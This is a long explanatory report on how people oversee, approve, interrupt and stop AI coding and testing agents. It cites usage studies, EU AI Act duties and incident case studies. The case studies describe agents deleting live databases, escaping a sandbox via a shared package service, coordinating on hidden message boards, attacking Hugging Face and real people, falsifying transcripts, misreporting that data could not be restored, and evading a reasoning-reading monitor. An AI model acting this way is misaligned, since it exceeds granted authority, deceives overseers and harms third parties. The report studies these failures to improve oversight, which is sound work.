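*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

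Rates of automatic approval and interruption can both rise because automatic approval changes when users correct the agent. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they turn the prompts off, interrupting is their main way to stop the agent partway through. Anthropic sees the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent.

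Interruptions can increase while oversight gets worse. Suppose an invoice agent proposes ten bad payments every month. A clerk who reviews each payment before it goes out refuses eight of them and never interrupts the agent. She then switches to automatic approval, watches the log, and interrupts the agent in time to prevent five. Her interruptions rise from zero to five a month, and the number of bad payments that get through rises from two to five.

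The interruptions also had little to do with danger. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In another 7% of cases, the user had already received enough help. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that new users started with manual approval because it was the default. The two averages also don't show whether the people who approved everything automatically were the same people who interrupted more.

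*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. Anthropic, using separate data, had found that Claude Code asked more often than people interrupted, especially on complex tasks. The two studies covered different groups of users and may have used different definitions, but operators can't count on an agent to ask before it goes wrong.

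Developers in these logs mostly corrected the agent after it had finished. They pushed back on about 46% of turns by reporting a failure, asking for a change or rejecting the result. The rate was similar in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, but those sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as sessions where people wrote all the code, according to an automated scanner. The projects may also have differed, but frequent correction evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone is checking for security problems.

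Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports that in 83% of the longest turns, people were active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. The definition of a turn explains much of this difference. A turn ends when a person types something, so a very long turn is one where nobody typed for a long time. The user may have been reading every line or may have left.

### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

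By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic suggests many people approve by reflex. The experiment with planted commands supports this, but the 97% approval rate does not prove it, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe.

In OpenAI's snapshot of its own staff's use, the automated reviewer denied only seven of the 720 requests it received from Codex. Its 99% approval rate was higher than that of Claude Code's users, which shows that a reviewer can approve nearly everything without being bored. Because the two products request approval for different actions, the rates don't show which reviewer is more careful.

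The sandbox, a boundary set in advance, also let 9,280 of the 10,000 actions in the snapshot run without a decision from anyone. Trębacz and colleagues call the figures illustrative and say that the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox's configuration. The snapshot does not establish that the 713 approved actions were safe, that the seven denied ones were dangerous, or that nothing harmful happened inside the sandbox. The users also worked for the company that makes the agent, so they may know how it behaves better than most customers do.

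Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the whole approach in terms of what the user wants. Rejecting one is also an ordinary part of working out what to do, and does not necessarily mean that the plan was unsafe.

This fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. An operator could use this tendency by asking for approval of a plan that states its limits, such as which folders the agent will change. The harness would still have to enforce those limits, because the agent may depart from the plan.

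People say they handle prompts more carefully than they do in experiments. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

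Most respondents still said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrative control of the computer (56.1%), although only 23.4% ruled out deletion. A developer who writes a limit like this as a rule no longer has to notice the one request that crosses it.

Developers who granted more autonomy didn't add more checks to compensate. Wu and colleagues, who also relied on volunteers' own accounts, compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with how often developers approved seven kinds of action without a close look. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, developers who gave their agents more autonomy approved actions this way more often. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and the use of other safeguards showed a reliable link. Developers of safety-critical systems were no more careful than the rest, and only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their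 agents did.

### When one permission allows almost anything

The 97% figure covers only prompts that appeared. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. Users can also reduce prompts by writing an *allow rule*, which approves in advance any command that matches a pattern. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs.

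Suppose an agent keeps asking to run `python test_invoices.py`, which tests a company's invoice software. The developer is tired of approving it and allows `python:*`, meaning any command that starts with "python". She expects the rule to cover a few test scripts. But a single Python command can contain a whole program, so the agent can now delete the project, read saved passwords, send files to another computer or start any other program without asking.

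Her harness may still prompt her before it runs the ordinary delete command. But if the agent deletes the same files through Python, the command starts with "python" and the harness lets it through. Unless a sandbox or some other outside limit applies, the rule lets the agent do roughly everything the developer's own account can do. The equivalent at the invoice company would be a manager who got tired of approving downloads of bank statements and so approved anything that began with logging in to the bank.

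A narrower rule could allow only `python test_invoices.py`. This is much better, but an agent that can edit that file can put any code in it and then run it. The developer would also have to protect the file or run the tests in a sandbox without passwords or a network connection.

Broad rules are common. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar programs that allow nearly as much. Its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of users with rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. In the second, about a quarter of all users had a very broad rule. The share of users with shell rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

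Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command starting with "python" outside the sandbox. One configuration file permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions turned off. Employees of an AI company presumably understand the risk better than most people, so a warning in the manual probably won't change the habit. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves it.

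These habits also affect what "manual approval" means in practice. A user may believe she is approving the agent's actions by hand when a rule she wrote months ago approves most of the important ones. To know what an agent can do, an operator therefore needs to check the rules in force as well as the mode.

### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic compared real sessions and found serious, unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The figures count harm at level 7 or above, where level 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. Auto mode had the lower rate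 at every harm level Anthropic tested.

The percentages describe sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already picked out. They could differ even if the two modes were equally safe, as in this invented example:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 6 | 6 |
| Total sessions flagged | 95 | 250 |
| Serious harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

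Here the risk is six sessions in 10,000 under either mode. Auto mode looks safer only because the software flagged many more of its harmless sessions. This could happen if, for example, a blocked command made the software more likely to flag a session. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or how many took place, so readers cannot calculate the risk per session.

Users also chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, the comparison overstates auto mode's benefit. But it could understate the benefit if people use auto mode for long, ambitious tasks, where more can go wrong. The best way to settle this would be to assign the mode at random and count serious harm across all sessions, including those the software didn't flag.

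The same caution applies to Anthropic's report that auto mode's users at business customers completed about 25% more proposed code changes, because productive developers may have adopted it sooner. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reports that the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. This shows that the classifier intervenes in ordinary work, but it doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

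### Outside software development

Published logs of how people approve and override agents in hospitals, banks or network operations are hard to find. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's February analysis of 998,481 *tool calls*, or individual requests to use a tool, by agents that customers had built on its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. Finance, customer service, sales and other business uses each made up at most a few percent.

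About 80% of these calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. People seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude made all of these judgements, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement were probably lower.

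Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in a sample of one million. Some agents retrieved patients' medical records, and others placed cryptocurrency trades with little human direction. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or part of a test, or whether someone at the customer's company reviewed an action later. The sample is made up of calls rather than agents, so an agent that edits hundreds of files is counted far more often than one that makes a single large payment.

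Anthropic says it is an open question whether other professions will move away from approving each action, as software developers have, and that the shift may be slower there or take a different form. Code is easy to test and compare before release, so it is reasonable to let an agent work and then inspect the result. Checking a diagnosis or a legal argument may take as much expertise as producing it. A clerk can check a payment quickly but may be unable to get the money back once it is sent.

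Surveys cover more industries but record what managers believe. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies in seven sectors, including finance and healthcare. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. The question covered chatbots and prediction software as well as agents, and a system that can act without review may not do so often.

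In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review the riskier ones. Only 13% described their agents as fully autonomous. Although 68% were highly confident that they could see which agents they had, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. A company can't set limits on agents it doesn't know about, so the figures on autonomy may cover only registered agents.

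### Could they stop an agent if they had to?

ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 professionals (*AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 2026). In the poll, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% believed they could do it within an hour. Some of those who didn't know may have colleagues who do, and some of those who believed they could do it within an hour may never have tried.

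Practice with these controls is a better sign of readiness. In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly.

Other surveys report higher figures for less demanding measures. Kiteworks' *Data Security & Compliance Risk* (2026) found that 64% of organisations ran AI in live use and 30% had formally deployed a kill switch, so fewer than half of those running AI could have had one. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) surveyed more than 800 decision-makers whose companies ran agents. It found that 30% had robust, fully tested ways to reverse an agent's actions, while another 43% said their recovery processes didn't cover every agent or type of incident. Kiteworks sells data security products, and the data-recovery company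 Rubrik supported the Economist Enterprise survey, so both companies have a commercial interest in finding gaps.

A kill switch can halt the invoice agent but cannot recover the payments it has made, and reversing payments is of limited use while the agent is still making new ones. Someone also has to notice the problem before using either control. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that detecting and responding to security incidents involving agents took hours and sometimes days.

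ISACA (2026) found that only 21% of European professionals thought their organisation could halt an AI system within half an hour. An invoice agent that pays €500 every two seconds and has no daily limit could pay out €450,000 in that time.

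## Incidents in which limits or overrides failed

The incidents below show what happened when people had to stop an AI system, which polls can't measure. Each raises the same questions: what authority the system had, who could narrow it, when those people knew something was wrong, how long the stop took, and what still had to be done afterward.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software business leaders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had repeatedly told the agent that a code freeze was in force, so it should change nothing. On the ninth day it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

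Lemkin was the operator, but he could narrow the agent's authority only by typing instructions. According to the UT Austin lecture, the agent used one credential for both the test and live databases, and no person saw the exact command before it ran. The command had already finished when Lemkin learned of it. Replit's chief executive later announced that the company would automatically separate the two databases and add a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. Either measure would have protected the live data, regardless of how the agent interpreted his instructions.

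PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live database in April 2026. A coding agent (the Cursor tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) ran into a login problem while working on the test system. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletion. The volume held both the database and its backups. Railway later recovered the data.

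The deletion took nine seconds, so only a limit set beforehand could have helped. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, or issued a narrower one if the hosting company had offered that option. Both steps require a company to remember that the credential exists.

### The tests that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their sandbox during an OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. It intended the agents to have no contact with the internet or each other, but they shared a login to an internal service that supplied software packages. They used the service to exchange messages and exploited flaws in it to get out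 of the sandbox.

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After the package service crashes, responders find that agents have administrator access to it. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
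| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 19 July | A new alert leads responders back to the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the evaluation and tells Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that everything running on the research model's family has stopped |
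| 29 July | They find one more version of the model still running and shut it down |

OpenAI's staff had the power to stop the evaluation on 27 June, and they had received an alert and traced it correctly. A better stop button would have made no difference. The evaluation kept running because the default was to continue unless someone decided to stop it. OpenAI has since reversed this default for its most severe alerts. According to Gulf News, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

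The intervention on 5 July closed the routes that responders knew about, but it was too narrow. The tests restarted two days later with agents that still had the same reasons to look for a way out. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or how much it mattered, although another team had seen it in May.

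Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed on parts of theirs. If any single agent had been stopped, even that one, the rest would still have had its findings.

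METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. The falsifications were small, but an operator who relied on those transcripts would have been misinformed about what she was stopping. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI responded, so the account of who knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI itself.

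Ending a process does not remove what it has stored. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Early on 20 July, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts, disable 311 storage areas that had served as message boards, and end six workloads the agents had started.

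OpenAI argues that its products are better protected than its tests were. Auto-review flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI ran it on records from the incident. In a new evaluation, the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT made the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. These results are reassuring for ordinary customers, though OpenAI designed both checks after it knew what to look for.

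### An hour to stop, and months to notice

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was stopped much more quickly. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The institute had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but the maintainer refused.

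The activity began on 25 July, but the institute's security staff received no alert until the morning of 28 July. The alert came from general network monitoring; the exercise itself was not being monitored. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines, but this did not remove what was already on the internet. One agent had left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. The institute had to work with GitHub to clear these up and to tell the people the agents had contacted.

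The institute had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it thought models trained to behave well did not need the instruction. Anthropic made the opposite mistake in its own security exercises by telling its models about a limit that did not exist. It told them in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the connection open. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during these exercises. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

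In one of these incidents, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent needs a working way to stop when it concludes that it should, though most discussion of stopping concerns the operator's button. Nobody found this incident until August. Anthropic had begun reviewing transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.

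The assessment tested whether a monitor would have caught the models sooner. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning, and about half when the reasoning was removed. This supports the design of Claude Code's classifier, which never sees the agent's explanations. In another incident, however, the monitor caught the model only because the model admitted the harm in its reasoning. Running two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without, would have caught both models.

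On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police page with a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's instructions, which The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes, forbade logging in, creating accounts, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

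According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model submitted it, and ended the testing process. Until then, the people who could have corrected the record did not know it was false. Anthropic told the police nine days after discovering the tip. The tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

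A more explicit instruction might not have been enough. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in another evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several because it expected one more confirmation page. The model seems to have intended to comply. Anthropic has now cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a limit that works whether or not the model understands the page. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it has also built a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

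### A trading program and a missile battery

These failures can also happen in software without a language model. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's staff had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function, which the new orders accidentally switched on. The function no longer received the signal that an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling, making over four million trades from 212 customer orders.

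Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Before the market opened, the system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks missiles and aircraft and can fire on them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. In March, a battery's computer classified one of the jets, a British Tornado, as a missile aimed at the battery, and the crew decided to fire. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. They had little information besides the computer's classification. Their communications equipment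 was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have revealed the error.

In April, a battery fired without anyone deciding to fire. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes the case in *Army of None* (2018). A commander responded to an apparent missile by ordering the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic firing mode, so it had been prevented from firing only because the launchers were not ready. It fired and hit a US Navy F/A-18, and no later order could have recalled the missile. Each setting made sense alone, but together they in effect gave the battery an authority to fire that the commander had not meant to grant.

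### Where the time went

The AI incidents and Knight's losses differ greatly in how long the problem went on before someone who could stop it found out, and in how long it then took to stop.

| Case | Time before the responsible people knew | Time from then to the stop | What the stop could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Until the deletion was over | None needed | The deletion, although a restore worked |
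| PocketOS | Until the deletion was over | None needed | The deletion, until Railway recovered the data |
| Hugging Face | 11 days from renewed internet access to the alert | 1 day to block the test, 10 to find the last running version | The intrusion and the copying of private code |
| AISI | Up to 3 days | Within an hour | Messages sent and accounts created |
| Police tip | 72 days | Anthropic ended the test after discovery | A false statement in police records |
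| Knight Capital | Warning emails arrived before trading began | About 45 minutes from the market's opening | Trades in 397 million shares |

In the AISI case, noticing the problem took up to 72 times as long as stopping it. Halving the time to stop would have saved half an hour, while live monitoring of the runs might have saved days. At Knight, by contrast, every minute taken to stop mattered, because losses grew by about $10 million a minute. The Hugging Face row slightly understates OpenAI's delay because it counts from 8 July. Staff had known of a problem since the alert of 27 June, 23 days before they blocked the evaluation.

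Broad credentials made several of these cases worse. At Replit and PocketOS, one credential connected a test system to live data. At OpenAI, one shared login connected agents that were meant to be separate. Narrower credentials would not have prevented the police tip, because anyone can submit a public form without credentials. To prevent such tips, Anthropic had to limit which sites the agent could reach.

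### When the override does the harm

Knight's first attempt to fix the problem increased its losses. Staff suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders arriving at those servers then switched on the old function there too. Staff were right that something had to be stopped, but they had no procedure for such an event.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, is the classic case of operators wrongly overriding an automatic safety system. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck, so cooling water drained out of the reactor. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. The operators saw the water level rising in one tank and concluded that the system was becoming too full, which they had been trained to avoid. Within minutes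 they shut off one pump and cut back the flow from the other. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the reactor's core melted.

John Kemeny's presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The commission did not blame only the operators. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and they took it to mean that the valve was shut. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had made the same mistake in 1977. The reactor there was at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that built both reactors then asked for clearer instructions, but these never reached Three Mile Island.

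Within weeks of the accident, the US nuclear regulator told similar plants to leave the emergency pumps running until temperature and pressure met stated conditions. Operators could still override the pumps, but only after checking specific readings.

Operators should therefore be as cautious about restricting a machine that prevents harm as they usually are about giving a machine more power. Suppose the invoice company's payment tool starts refusing dozens of bills because their account numbers do not match. If the bills are forged, a clerk who assumes the tool is faulty and switches off the check would repeat the operators' mistake.

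### Testing whether everything has stopped

The indicator light at Three Mile Island showed only that a valve had been ordered to close, not whether it had closed. A screen that reads "agent stopped" can mislead in the same way if a sub-agent is still working.

A *stand-down drill* is meant to expose such failures before they cause harm. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a drill in which an organisation tells its agents to stand down, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer use any system. The organisation should run the drill before it gives the agents access to real systems, and while they are working as a team. The article cites the Hugging Face incident as the reason, since tests of one agent at a time can miss what many can do together.

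The invoice company could run such a drill on a copy of its payment system. Its six finance agents would be busy, with payments waiting in a queue, a job scheduled for that evening and a sub-agent that had lost its connection. The manager would press stop, and her staff would then check that:

- every credential the agents held now fails when a separate program tries to use it;
- the test bank's own records contain no payment after the stop;
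- the queued and scheduled payments have not moved;
- no new agent can pick up the work from notes, keys or accounts that the old ones left;
- the clerks can pay an urgent bill by hand.

The separate program matters because a well-behaved agent may stop when told even if its password still works, so a drill that only monitored the agents would test their obedience rather than the controls. Models that suspect a test might also behave better than usual, but a revoked password won't work however the model behaves.

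Eurasia Review's opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recommends measuring how long it takes to withdraw authority from the whole system. As with driver takeovers, the average can be misleading. If five agents lose access in two seconds but the disconnected sub-agent keeps a valid permission for nine minutes, the company is exposed for nine minutes. The company would have to repeat the drill after any change of model, tools or permissions, because a new tool may give agents a way to act that the existing stop does not cover.

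How far the stop must reach depends partly on what lies outside the agent. According to August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cited by Gulf News, emergency controls may need to cut network access and the link between agents and the computers that run their models. Someone also has to check whether payment instructions already sent to the bank are pending, complete or still cancellable.

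A drill would probably have exposed the leftover keys at OpenAI and the unconnected limit at Knight. It would have helped less on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff were able to stop the evaluation but judged it unnecessary. To prepare for that, the company would also have to rehearse the decision by giving on-call staff an ambiguous alert and seeing whether they stop the run.

### How often this happens

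These cases are known because something went wrong and someone published it. They can disprove a general claim, such as that a written freeze is enough to protect a database, but cannot establish how often agents exceed their limits, because that depends heavily on what one counts.

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from security exercises in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500 transcripts. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found all seven, or about one in 69 million, but nothing else as severe. The second rate is lower mainly because most of those transcripts involved no security exercise and no route to the internet. A company could not use either rate to predict how often an agent with its own tools and permissions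 will go wrong.

At AISI, agents overstepped in ten of 122 runs, or 8%. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not reliable estimates of the two models' natural rates. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules, and the runs were not independent, because some later agents built on what an earlier one had left online. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

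The Patriot's record also depends on what is counted. According to the Defense Science Board's 2005 review, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the Iraq campaign, so Patriot batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. But the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, all with certain or probable success, so two of the 11 targets they brought down were friendly.

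Published reports rarely cover stops that work, so there is no matching set of successes to compare with these failures. A lack of reported incidents is also not good evidence of safety. Anthropic discovered its January incident seven months later by reviewing transcripts, and a company that kept no transcripts could not have discovered it.

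## What law, standards and military policy require

Knight Capital paid a $12 million penalty for breaking a US rule that required stockbrokers to have limits that could block an order. No law yet sets such precise requirements for AI agents in general. The European Union's AI Act, which comes closest, requires human oversight of many AI systems but sets no standard for how well the oversight has to work.

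### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act's oversight duties cover *high-risk* systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, assess people's credit (such as a bank's system for assessing personal loans), help run critical infrastructure or keep certain regulated products safe. The duties would not normally cover an agent that only pays a company's invoices.

The Act splits responsibility between the *provider*, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Here the deployer is the bank, and its loan officers are the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the main oversight rule, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

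- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to apply, or do both. For example, a bank's loan software might hold every refusal until an officer confirms it, or the manual might tell the bank to recheck one refusal in ten. The software enforces the hold, but an officer may still confirm refusals without reading them, and the recheck happens only if the bank sets aside time for it.

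A loan officer can reverse a refusal by writing to the applicant. An AI agent's emails and payments often cannot be reversed, so a person can override them only if the system requires approval before the agent acts.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a precise requirement for only one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate. An inspector can check that two people signed off on a match, but not how carefully they examined it.

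### Who oversees, and when they must suspend the system

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A loan officer who needs a regional manager's permission to overturn a wrong refusal arguably lacks the authority, and one who has 30 seconds for each case lacks the support.

If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the regulator. The deployer does not have to wait for proof. OpenAI adopted a similar default for its most severe alerts after the Hugging Face incident.

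Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short, since Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

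### Effective oversight with no test

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, how quickly, or under what workload. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could refuse any command, yet they approved 86% of the dangerous ones. A bank whose loan officers did as badly could still show an inspector a manual, a training course and a stop button as evidence of oversight.

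The duty concerning automation bias is particularly hard to enforce. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause this bias, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address these causes. An officer may know about automation bias and still approve 200 cases in a morning because her targets require it. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

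*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which are simple but may pass oversight that does not work, with experiments on real overseers, which are more informative but take far more effort.

As a rough calculation, suppose a regulator wants loan officers to catch 80% of wrong decisions, and tests each officer with 20 errors planted among old cases. With a pass mark of 16, an officer who really catches 60% of errors would pass only about 5% of the time, but one who really catches 80% would fail about 37% of the time. With 100 planted errors and a pass mark of 70, the better officer would pass 99% of the time and the weaker one about 2%. The bank would also have to repeat the test whenever the software or the workload changed much.

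### The draft European standard

A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, could supply some of the missing detail. The German standards body DIN published its edition as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Companies will not have to follow the standard, but if the European Commission cites the final version in the EU's Official Journal, the law will presume that a system built to it meets the requirements the standard covers.

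The draft has one clause on the time available to react and another on cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It divides oversight measures into review after the decision, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and the functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state.

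For agents, reaction time may matter most. A provider that had to compare how fast an agent acts with how fast a person can react would soon see that it needed to set limits in advance.

DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October. The text can still change, but the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports a decision under which the standards bodies may publish a key draft without the usual formal vote if its enquiry vote is positive.

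### Handing over control, and what it costs

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop that ends in a safe state, but the Act does not define one. ISO's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a voluntary specification also known as ISO/IEC TS 8200, defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or a loss of control. It counts an uncertain state as unsafe. By that definition, halting an invoice agent halfway through a batch does not leave it in a safe state if nobody can tell which payments went out.

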